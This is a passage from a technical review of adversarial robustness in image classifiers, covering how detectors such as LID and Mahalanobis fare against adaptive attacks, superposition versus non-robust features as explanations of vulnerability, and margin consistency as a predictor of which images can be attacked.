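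The two rows for LID differ by up to 17 points, and neither is consistently higher, so LID's success depends heavily on the network and the attack settings. In Ma and colleagues' test, it scored 82.5% on the basic iterative method when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and 99.8% when the attack ran for a fixed number of steps. The detectors were also trained on examples of the attack they were tested on. When Lee and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM alone, it still reached 93.9% on Carlini–Wagner images, but its score on DeepFool images fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

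Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) soon found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made with a different network. This is a serious weakness because an attacker without access to the defended network would naturally use another one.

### Attacked images inside normal clusters

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits to gather the features of each class around a fixed centre, then attacked images so that the network would mistake them for other digits. The features of the attacked images formed their own clusters, which overlapped the clusters of clean images from the classes they imitated. The same overlap appeared in an ordinary classifier and in networks with three existing detectors, one of them based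 on LID.

These observations come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, and attacks that target a particular class are especially likely to land near it. But the observations agree with Su and colleagues' later measurements, in which attacked images moved to another class's cluster even when the attack had no target class.

As a remedy, Joe and colleagues trained an encoder that maps adversarial examples to their own cluster. Each class has a fixed centre, and adversarial examples have one at the origin. During training, the researchers repeatedly attack the current network. If an attacked image's features land close enough to a wrong class's centre to pass as normal, training pulls them towards the origin. Otherwise, training pulls them back to the centre of the image's original class. The finished detector picks the class centre nearest to an image's features and rejects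 the image if that centre is too far away.

An attack designed to evade a detector can put an image's feature vector inside a normal cluster of the wrong class, where the detector accepts it. Joe and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed on CIFAR-10, with each detector set to reject 1% of clean images. For the two adversarially trained networks, the detector rejects low-confidence predictions.

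| Defence | Attacks that succeed at 0.03 | At 0.06 | Worst of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LID | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| TRADES | 40% | 82% | 99% |
| Encoder without a cluster for attacks | 55% | 89% | 94% |
| Encoder with a cluster for attacks | 40% | 61% | 72% |

The ten attacks include several norms. The budgets of 0.03 and 0.06 are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the first is about 8/255.

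Ma and colleagues had run a similar test, and their attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in every dataset. In the later test, the LID detector stopped none of the attacks, because the first evaluation, like that of the clustering losses, had used an attack that was too weak. Papernot and McDaniel reported worse results for their own method. Their attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, though the perturbations were large and often left the digit ambiguous to a human.

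The encoder without the extra cluster also trains on attacked images, but pulls all of them back to their original classes. Adding the cluster reduced successful attacks from 55% to 40%, so separating the attacked features helped. The encoder with the cluster did better than TRADES with a confidence threshold at the larger budget and in other norms, but not at the budget used in training.

### Limiting how far an attack can move

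In an ordinary network, an attack can easily land inside another cluster, since a tiny change can give an image almost the same feature vector as an unrelated one. A detector that uses only the feature vector cannot distinguish two images that share the same one. In adversarially trained networks, Engstrom and colleagues needed changes far larger than the training budget to get such a match. An attack within that budget is therefore more likely to leave the feature vector short of the other cluster, where a detector might detect it.

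In the two-dimensional example, the ship and truck means are 16 apart. An attack that starts at the ship mean has to move the feature vector more than 8 towards the truck mean to change the label, and about 11.1 for the detector to accept the result as a truck. The detector therefore helps only against attacks that can move the vector more than 8 but less than about 11.1. Tighter clusters would raise the 11.1 towards 16, but an attack that can move the vector by 16 defeats the detector however tight the clusters are.

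Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the same factor of two holds in input space. Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. We can turn it into a classifier that resists attacks within ε/2. Given an attacked image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds lies within ε of the clean image, by the triangle inequality, so the detector's label for it is correct.

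The search would be far too slow to run in practice, but the argument can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr calculated that Lee and colleagues' detection results at a budget of 20/255 imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier he compared it with reached 59%, and the leading RobustBench entry of 2024 falls short of 81% even at the easier budget of 8/255. The results for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Such detectors are possible in principle, but Tramèr thought it more likely that the evaluations had missed attacks. Joe and colleagues' results for the Mahalanobis detector support his view.

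### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look at how an attack's effect grows from layer to layer instead of where the features end up. When they compared clean images with altered versions, the difference grew by more than the normal amount at some layer in about 88% of attacked images, but in only 4% of harmlessly altered ones. A detector has no clean version to compare with, so they train small networks to reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last layer's, and treat large errors concentrated in a few layers as a sign of attack. A second score measures how unstable the output is when the image changes slightly. Like the creators of the older detectors, they report strong detection of standard attacks. They also examine attacks adapted to the detector.

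Tests against informed attackers have become more common. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, includes them in its final evaluation. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors directly on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and thresholds that rejected about 5% of clean images. A simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores correlations between features, accepted every successful adversarial example. Two detectors based on the network's output scores accepted more than 99%.

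Their own detector accepted 57%. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks against both networks. The detector rejects an image when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. The rate stayed at 57% for two kinds of ℓ∞ attack that the verifier had not trained on, but rose to 96% for an attack limited in Euclidean distance.

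Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the method with parts removed. For each class, they had identified a pattern of activations that distinguishes real members from attacked images imitating them, and used these patterns to make the training attacks look more like normal members of the target class. Leaving the patterns out reduced the share of attacks accepted from 57% to 51%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images. In a separate comparison, removing the verifier's adversarial training raised the share of attacks accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%.

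## Overlapping feature directions as a source of vulnerability

The defences and detectors described so far all depend on where an image's feature vector lies. A second geometric explanation concerns feature directions, along which a network represents properties such as fur or wheels. If a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, so changing one property also changes the values the network computes for others. An attacker could make small changes to many properties that add up to a large change in the one that decides the label.

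### Three properties in two dimensions

The name for this packing is *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Take a layer with two dimensions that represents three properties: fur, wheels and wings. If all three matter equally, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

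$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad v_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

An image with these properties in amounts $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ has the feature vector $f=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. The network's reading of property $j$ is

$$v_j\cdot f \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the correct reading and the sum is *interference*. Here every product $v_j\cdot v_i$ is −0.5, so an image with only fur gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next step replaces negative readings with zero, as the ReLU function does, the result is correct. But an image with both fur and wheels gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network reads each at half strength. Superposition therefore works better when properties are *sparse*, meaning absent from most images, because they then seldom interfere. When Elhage and colleagues made the properties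 in their data sparser, the networks represented more of them. With five properties and two dimensions, a network given dense data represented two and dropped the rest, while one given very sparse data arranged all five in a pentagon.

An attacker can deliberately create the combinations that rarely occur by chance. Suppose the attacker can change the amount of each feature by 0.1 and wants to hide the fur. Lowering the fur by 0.1 reduces its reading from 1 to 0.9. Raising wheels and wings by 0.1 each reduces the fur reading by another 0.05 per feature, to 0.8. If the feature directions were at right angles, raising wheels and wings would not affect the fur reading.

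The effect grows with the number of properties. If 100 other properties each overlap with fur by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the fur reading by 0.5, although each change contributes only 0.005. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, and the typical shift would be 0.05.

If the Euclidean size of the whole change is limited, the reading can move by at most that limit times $\sqrt{\sum_i (v_j\cdot v_i)^2}$, where the sum includes $j$ itself. For the triangle, this factor is $\sqrt{1.5}$, about 1.22. When the directions are evenly spread, the sum equals the number of properties per dimension, so with four properties per dimension an attacker can move the reading twice as far as without overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

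### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace attacks to the data instead. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that mean nothing to a human. Let $g$ be a function that measures how strongly a pattern appears in an image, scaled to have mean zero, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The pattern is *useful* if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]>0$. It is *robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

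$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust pattern is useful but not robustly useful.

Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust patterns alone. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

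When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images and 10% for guessing. When they gave each class a fixed replacement, such as labeling all dogs as cats, accuracy was 43.7%. The second result is more impressive because shape and other obvious cues then point consistently to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The perturbations must have contained real information about the new classes.

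In a companion experiment, they rebuilt each training image from its feature vector in an adversarially trained network, using the same kind of search as Engstrom and colleagues. A network trained normally on these images was fairly robust, while one trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's feature vectors had almost no robustness. This suggests that changing the training data can remove much of the fragility without changing the training method.

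Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every attack works this way. They cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that a new network can train on without learning anything useful about ordinary images.

### Can both accounts hold?

If adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, the same property can be fragile in a network where its direction overlaps with those that decide the label, and robust in a network where it is at right angles to them. Adding dimensions should then help. If the vulnerability comes from the data instead, a network that uses every predictive pattern will be fragile however many dimensions it has.

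Superposition cannot be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues' linear classifiers have no narrow layer in which properties must share dimensions, yet after ordinary training they lost most of their accuracy under PGD attacks.

The relabelled images are also hard for the superposition account to explain. If attacks exploited only accidental overlaps inside one network, a new network trained on these images should learn nothing about unaltered ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reply that an attack activates combinations of properties that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. This is possible, but they did not test it, and by making this argument they concede much of what Ilyas and colleagues argued.

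The two accounts are compatible, since a network can rely on fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions. They differ most clearly on why attacks *transfer*, meaning why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues say attacks transfer because both networks have learned the same fragile patterns. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. On the superposition account, the networks must also have arranged the patterns at similar angles.

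### Attacks on toy classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) introduces a task that separates these possibilities. The input contains some numbers for each class, most of them zero, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and computes scores for $k$ classes from them. Because the correct label is always known, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

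Let $W$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the final layer's weight vectors for the original class and the target. A perturbation δ changes the gap between their scores by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W\delta$. For a fixed Euclidean size, this is largest when

$$\delta\;\propto\;W^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The best attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction and $w_t-w_s$. Under superposition, it also changes numbers that belong to neither class.

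The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in this direction, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the score gap is this same vector whether or not the classes overlap. An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the alignment and found it even in networks with a dimension for every class, where the attacks failed.

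The better evidence is that none of Stevinson and colleagues' 1,000 attack attempts succeeded at any budget when there were as many dimensions as classes. The table shows how robust accuracy fell as they added classes without adding dimensions, and what the replication found.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
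|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The individual figures differ by up to 19 points, partly because the replication trained its networks for longer and used a stronger attack than the one in the original code. The trend is the same in all four columns.

A linear network needs only $k-1$ dimensions to find the largest of $k$ totals, because it can place the classes at the corners of a simplex, as in neural collapse. With fewer dimensions, some inputs with different correct labels must have identical feature vectors, so no final layer can classify them all correctly. Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so ordinary accuracy stays high, but an attacker can look for them.

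To study how attacks transfer between networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks arranged the classes in different orders around the plane, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When every class tended to be active alongside its neighbours in a fixed cycle, all the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The networks in the first group had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so shared patterns alone did not make attacks transfer.

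The replication again found the same trend with different magnitudes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the arrangements form because the directions for properties that often occur together move to right angles, which keeps them from interfering. In the replication, this happened only when there were enough dimensions. When there were too few, the directions tilted towards each other and merged.

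### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

In the toy networks, an attack that moves an input from one class to another also changes the scores of unrelated classes, by amounts that depend on the angles between feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final one. For every successful attack, they compared the score changes predicted for the other classes from the final layer's weights with the changes the perturbation produced, as estimated from the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

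The networks with the high correlation were somewhat less realistic, since the CIFAR-10 transformers with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% for those with ten. The low correlation may be more informative, because attacks on the ten-dimensional networks still succeeded at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, even though overlap between the class directions explained little about these attacks.

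Neural collapse supports the same conclusion. When class directions form a perfect simplex, every other class overlaps equally with "ship" and "truck", so moving a feature vector from one towards the other leaves the remaining scores unchanged. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplex as, in a sense, the least superposition possible. Ordinary networks approach this arrangement yet have almost no robustness, so overlap between their class directions cannot be the main cause. If superposition is responsible, it must involve properties other than class, probably in earlier layers.

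However, an ordinary transformer can behave as if it had a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, out of a possible 384, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it may matter most in networks short of capacity.

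### Intervening in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tried to establish cause and effect by changing superposition and measuring robustness, then doing the reverse. Their toy networks compress 100 properties into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

They measured superposition as $\|W\|_F^2/20$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. A property's direction has a length close to 1 if the network represents the property and close to 0 if it ignores it, so this measure is roughly the number of represented properties per dimension.

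Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, limited to 10% of the average input's Euclidean length, and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Networks with more properties per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the properties formed opposite pairs, an arrangement in which each interferes with only one other. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, but they argue that this should have hidden the trend rather than created it, because sparser inputs leave fewer active outputs for the attack to exploit.

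Gorton and Lewis next trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than normally trained ones, and in the pair examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the number of features per dimension is evidently not the only factor. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit.

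*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduced the finding that adversarial training reduces superposition. Building on Ilyas and colleagues' account, Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust properties, which leaves fewer to pack in. To test this, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 properties strong, with values up to 6, and the other 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak properties at all four sparsity levels, including two at which ordinary networks dropped none.

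The outcome was almost inevitable, because the attack budget is roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak property could take. But the argument reveals a gap in the case that superposition causes vulnerability. If adversarial training removes fragile patterns, superposition will fall as a side effect, even if overlap had nothing to do with the original weakness. Both accounts therefore predict that superposition will fall after adversarial training.

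### Measuring superposition in ResNet-18

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of properties or their directions, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should leave a larger error. They trained autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at increasing budgets. The error was lower for the more robust networks, whether the autoencoders were allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions per vector.

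Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that could lower the error, but adversarial training also discards fine detail, lowers clean accuracy and draws related classes together. Any of these effects could lower the error by making the activations simpler to describe. They rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, which accounts for differences in scale but not for these effects.

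The measure could even indicate less superposition when classes interfere more. If a network's activations came to vary in only six dimensions, an autoencoder with eight directions could reproduce them well, which Gorton and Lewis would count as less superposition. But in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, a fall to six dimensions went with much more interference between classes.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the directions that the autoencoders used for attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, as one would expect if attacks worked by activating many overlapping properties. Under FGSM it rose only to 128. The comparison with clean images does not rule out the possibility that an autoencoder needs more directions for any activation vector unlike those it was trained on.

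Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a conflicting result with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, then calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each direction $i$ accounts for. The *effective number* of directions is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F=4$, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this ratio by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the later ones. In smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing, adversarial training tended to raise the ratio for easy tasks or wide networks and lower it for hard tasks or narrow networks.

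If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, a network should not become more robust while its superposition quadruples. But $F$ measures how evenly a layer uses its directions, not the angles between them, so a high value does not show that the directions interfere in ways an attacker can exploit. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ for comparisons rather than as a literal count. Both ResNet-18 results thus rely on an autoencoder to detect overlap, and neither group could change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

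### Deep, narrow networks

Another objection is that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. If superposition causes vulnerability, they should be less robust, because a narrow layer has fewer dimensions in which to represent its properties. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and compared designs that needed the same amount of computation. Robustness improved as they made the networks deeper and narrower, until the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the width multipliers reached about 7 to 3. *Robust Principles* (2023) likewise recommends making networks narrower relative to their depth than a standard ResNet-50.

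This counts against a simple rule that narrow layers make networks fragile. But superposition depends on the number of properties per dimension, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. A deep network can spread its work over more layers, so each layer may need to represent fewer properties. All the networks were adversarially trained, which may already have removed many of the properties that would have overlapped. Robustness fell rapidly beyond the best ratio. Overcrowded layers could explain that, as could the difficulty of training very deep networks.

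Width also affects robustness in ways other than overlap. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding parameters does not necessarily make a network more robust, and that reducing width or depth can help. According to *Robust Principles*, reducing either in the last stage lowers the network's Lipschitz constant. A narrower layer could therefore limit how far an attack moves the feature vector and also force more properties to overlap. Robust accuracy alone cannot separate these two effects.

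## Predicting which inputs can be attacked

Robust accuracy is an average over images. The TRADES network on RobustBench withstands attack on about half of its test images and fails on the rest. If the feature margin protects an image, it should predict which images fall in each group before anyone runs an attack. Comparing images within one network also avoids the rescaling problem, because multiplying all the features by ten changes every feature margin by the same factor. This comparison only makes sense for networks with some robustness, because in an ordinary network nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual budget.

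### Margin consistency

Another name for a class score is a *logit*, so the gap between an image's top two scores is its *logit margin*, $d_{\text{out}}$. It costs nothing extra to compute, since the network produces the scores anyway. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network *margin-consistent* if the logit margin and the input margin $d_{\text{in}}$ put any two images in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{in}}(x_2)\iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

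An image is vulnerable at budget ε if its input margin is at most ε. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates vulnerable images from robust ones.

If the network is margin-consistent, a threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones. The threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. The other vulnerable images have input margins no larger than that, so their logit margins are at or below the threshold. The robust images have larger input margins, so their logit margins are above it.

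Now suppose that the logit margins rank two images in the opposite order to their input margins. Image A has an input margin of 4/255 and a logit margin of 3, while image B has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 2. At a budget of 8/255, A is vulnerable and B is robust. Any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag A as vulnerable also flags B, so no threshold classifies both images correctly at that budget.

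The theorem nearly restates the definition, so the more important question is how closely trained networks satisfy that definition. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that they do, because it gives only a lower bound on the input margin. With a constant of 1, images with feature margins of 2 and 3 have input margins of at least 2 and 3, but the first image's input margin could be 10 while the second's is 3.

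### Kendall's τ

*Kendall's τ* measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of items:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Here is an example with four images.

| Image | Input margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/255 | 0.5 |
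| B | 5/255 | 2.0 |
| C | 9/255 | 1.5 |
| D | 12/255 | 4.0 |

There are six pairs, and the rankings disagree only about B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the budget. At 3/255, only A is vulnerable, and a threshold of 1 separates it from the others. At 8/255, A and B are vulnerable, and any threshold that flags B also wrongly flags C.

AUROC here is the probability that a random vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so it compares only pairs with one image of each kind. At a budget of 8/255 there are four such pairs, and the vulnerable image has the smaller margin in three of them, so the AUROC is 75%.

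### Results for 32 networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, mostly from RobustBench. They estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, and set no limit on the size of that change.

These estimates are upper bounds, so they could be too large. To check them, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This suggests the estimates are about right near 8/255, but it is little evidence about much larger or smaller margins.

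In 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained by Ding and colleagues in 2020 and the other by Xu and colleagues in 2023. The table gives detection results at a budget of 8/255. "False alarms" is the share of robust images that fall below a threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Network | Score | τ | AUROC | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
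|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.75 | 95.9% | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| Best ranking, CIFAR-100 | Logit margin | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% | 41.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% | 63.9% |

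In the TRADES network, which is typical, a threshold on the logit margin misses one in 20 vulnerable images and rejects a quarter of the robust ones. The margin is therefore good enough to choose which images to examine more closely, but not to certify any of them as robust.

The pattern also held outside the main test. In ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist Euclidean attacks, τ was between 0.66 and 0.80. In five ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images, it was between 0.63 and 0.78.

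Within most adversarially trained networks, images closer to the boundary in feature space tend to be easier to attack. This is the best support so far for the predictive version of the geometric explanation.

### The two exceptions

In the two exceptions, replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin it approximates raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 in one network and from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other. The approximation was therefore not at fault, and the distance to the boundary in feature space is itself a poor guide to which inputs can be attacked in these networks.

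Both networks come from methods that explicitly train for larger input margins. Two cases are too few to show that the methods are responsible, and Ding and colleagues' network for Euclidean attacks had a τ of 0.66.

Ngnawé and colleagues then tested whether the feature vectors contained information about the input margin that the logit margin missed. They trained a small network, with five layers of 512 neurons, to predict the input margin from the feature vector, using 5,000 training images with estimated input margins. On the test images, this learned *pseudo-margin* raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

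So the position of a feature vector helps predict vulnerability in these networks, but not simply through its distance from the boundary. This is weaker support for the geometric explanation, which gives a reason for distance to matter but not for an arbitrary function of position to matter. The pseudo-margin also has to be trained on thousands of attacked images, and it still ranks images less well than the plain logit margin does in the other 30 networks.

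### Why the margins might agree

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two margins agree when the layers before the last one preserve distances locally, up to a constant scale. If $F$ stands for those layers and $x'$ is an input near $x$, this means

$$\|x-x'\| = \kappa\,\|F(x)-F(x')\|,$$

at least in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. If κ is the same around every image, the input margin is κ times the feature margin, and the rankings match. If κ varies, they may not. An image with a feature margin of 2 and a κ of 1 has an input margin of 2, while one with a feature margin of 1 and a κ of 3 has an input margin of 3.

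To test this, they measured how far each image's feature vector was from that of its closest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The result fits the hypothesis but does not show that κ is constant, since the distances could rise together without staying in proportion.

The ranking can also be correct when the features don't preserve distances. In the earlier example with one number, the feature was $\tanh(kx)$. An input further from 0 always has a larger feature in absolute value, so the ranking is perfect for every $k$, even though $k = 100$ squeezes the features of 0.05 and 0.5 almost together. However, standard single-precision arithmetic rounds $\tanh(100x)$ to exactly 1 once $x$ is above about 0.1, so a computer would give all those inputs the same margin.

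Complete neural collapse would have the same effect. If all images in a class had the same feature vector, they would have the same logit margin, however much their input margins differed. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks never collapse completely, and argue that the remaining deviations from the class mean carry the information about vulnerability. They did not measure how τ changes as a network approaches collapse.

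This is a problem for the geometric explanation, which treats compact classes as protective. As classes become more compact, their geometry becomes less useful for predicting which images are protected.

### A good ranking in a weak network

Kendall's τ depends only on how the images are ranked. If we divided every input margin in the four-image example by ten, τ would still be 0.67, but all four images, instead of two, would be vulnerable at 8/255. A network can therefore have a high τ without being robust.

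This also happens in real networks. One of the CIFAR-100 networks had a τ of 0.83 but a robust accuracy of 18.95%, while Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a τ of 0.43 and a robust accuracy of 63.89%. Ngnawé and colleagues found that τ did not depend on robust accuracy on either dataset.

The logit margin below which an image is likely to be vulnerable differs between networks. To catch 95% of the vulnerable images, the threshold had to be 2.87 in the TRADES network and 11.04 in a ResNet-18 trained with Madry and colleagues' method. An image with a logit margin of 5 would therefore be flagged as vulnerable only in the ResNet-18. Setting the threshold for a new network requires attacking a sample of images in it first.

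Ngnawé and colleagues used such a sample to estimate robust accuracy. They attacked 500 random test images, used the results to choose a logit-margin threshold, and counted the correctly classified images in the full test set with margins above it. For most networks, even 300 attacked images brought the average error below two percentage points. But an estimate that simply used the robust accuracy of 300 random images would also be off by only about two points on average, so the logit margins may not add much.

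The method is also untested against an attacker who knows about it. FAB's adversarial examples would not have passed as robust, since 99% of those for the TRADES network had logit margins of at most 0.17. But FAB stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. An attack that went further into the wrong class could produce a larger logit margin, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

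### Later work on the margins

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to microscope slides of lung cancer. They use the logit margin to identify slides on which the network's decision is fragile, and give those slides more weight in training. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as measuring the alignment between feature space and the logits. This differs from comparing logit margins with input margins estimated by an attack, so the figures do not show that margin consistency extends to medical images.

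They also found that a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of slides with the same label, separated the cancer subtypes better but tended to erase fine differences in tissue structure. They added a loss term to preserve those differences. Erasing them is a practical example of the concern about neural collapse, though they wanted to keep medically useful detail rather than information about attacks.

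*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the guaranteed bound, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, to derive guarantees for detecting attacks. Unlike a ranking, these guarantees depend on the actual size of the margin, so they improve with any training method that enlarges the margins of clean images.

### Which classes an attack confuses

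The logit margin indicates how easily an attack can change an image's label, and the distances between class means might indicate the new label. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacked inputs move to the nearest class, and used distances between classes to predict the likely targets. Their test was weak because it used only FGSM and four undefended networks. They also seem to have measured distances between inputs, grouped by the network's labels, rather than between activations.

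Bai and colleagues made the comparison in the penultimate layer of adversarially trained networks. With $Z_a$ as the mean feature vector of class $a$, they computed

$$D(a,b)=\frac{\|Z_a-Z_b\|_2}{\max_{c\ne a}\|Z_a-Z_c\|_2}$$

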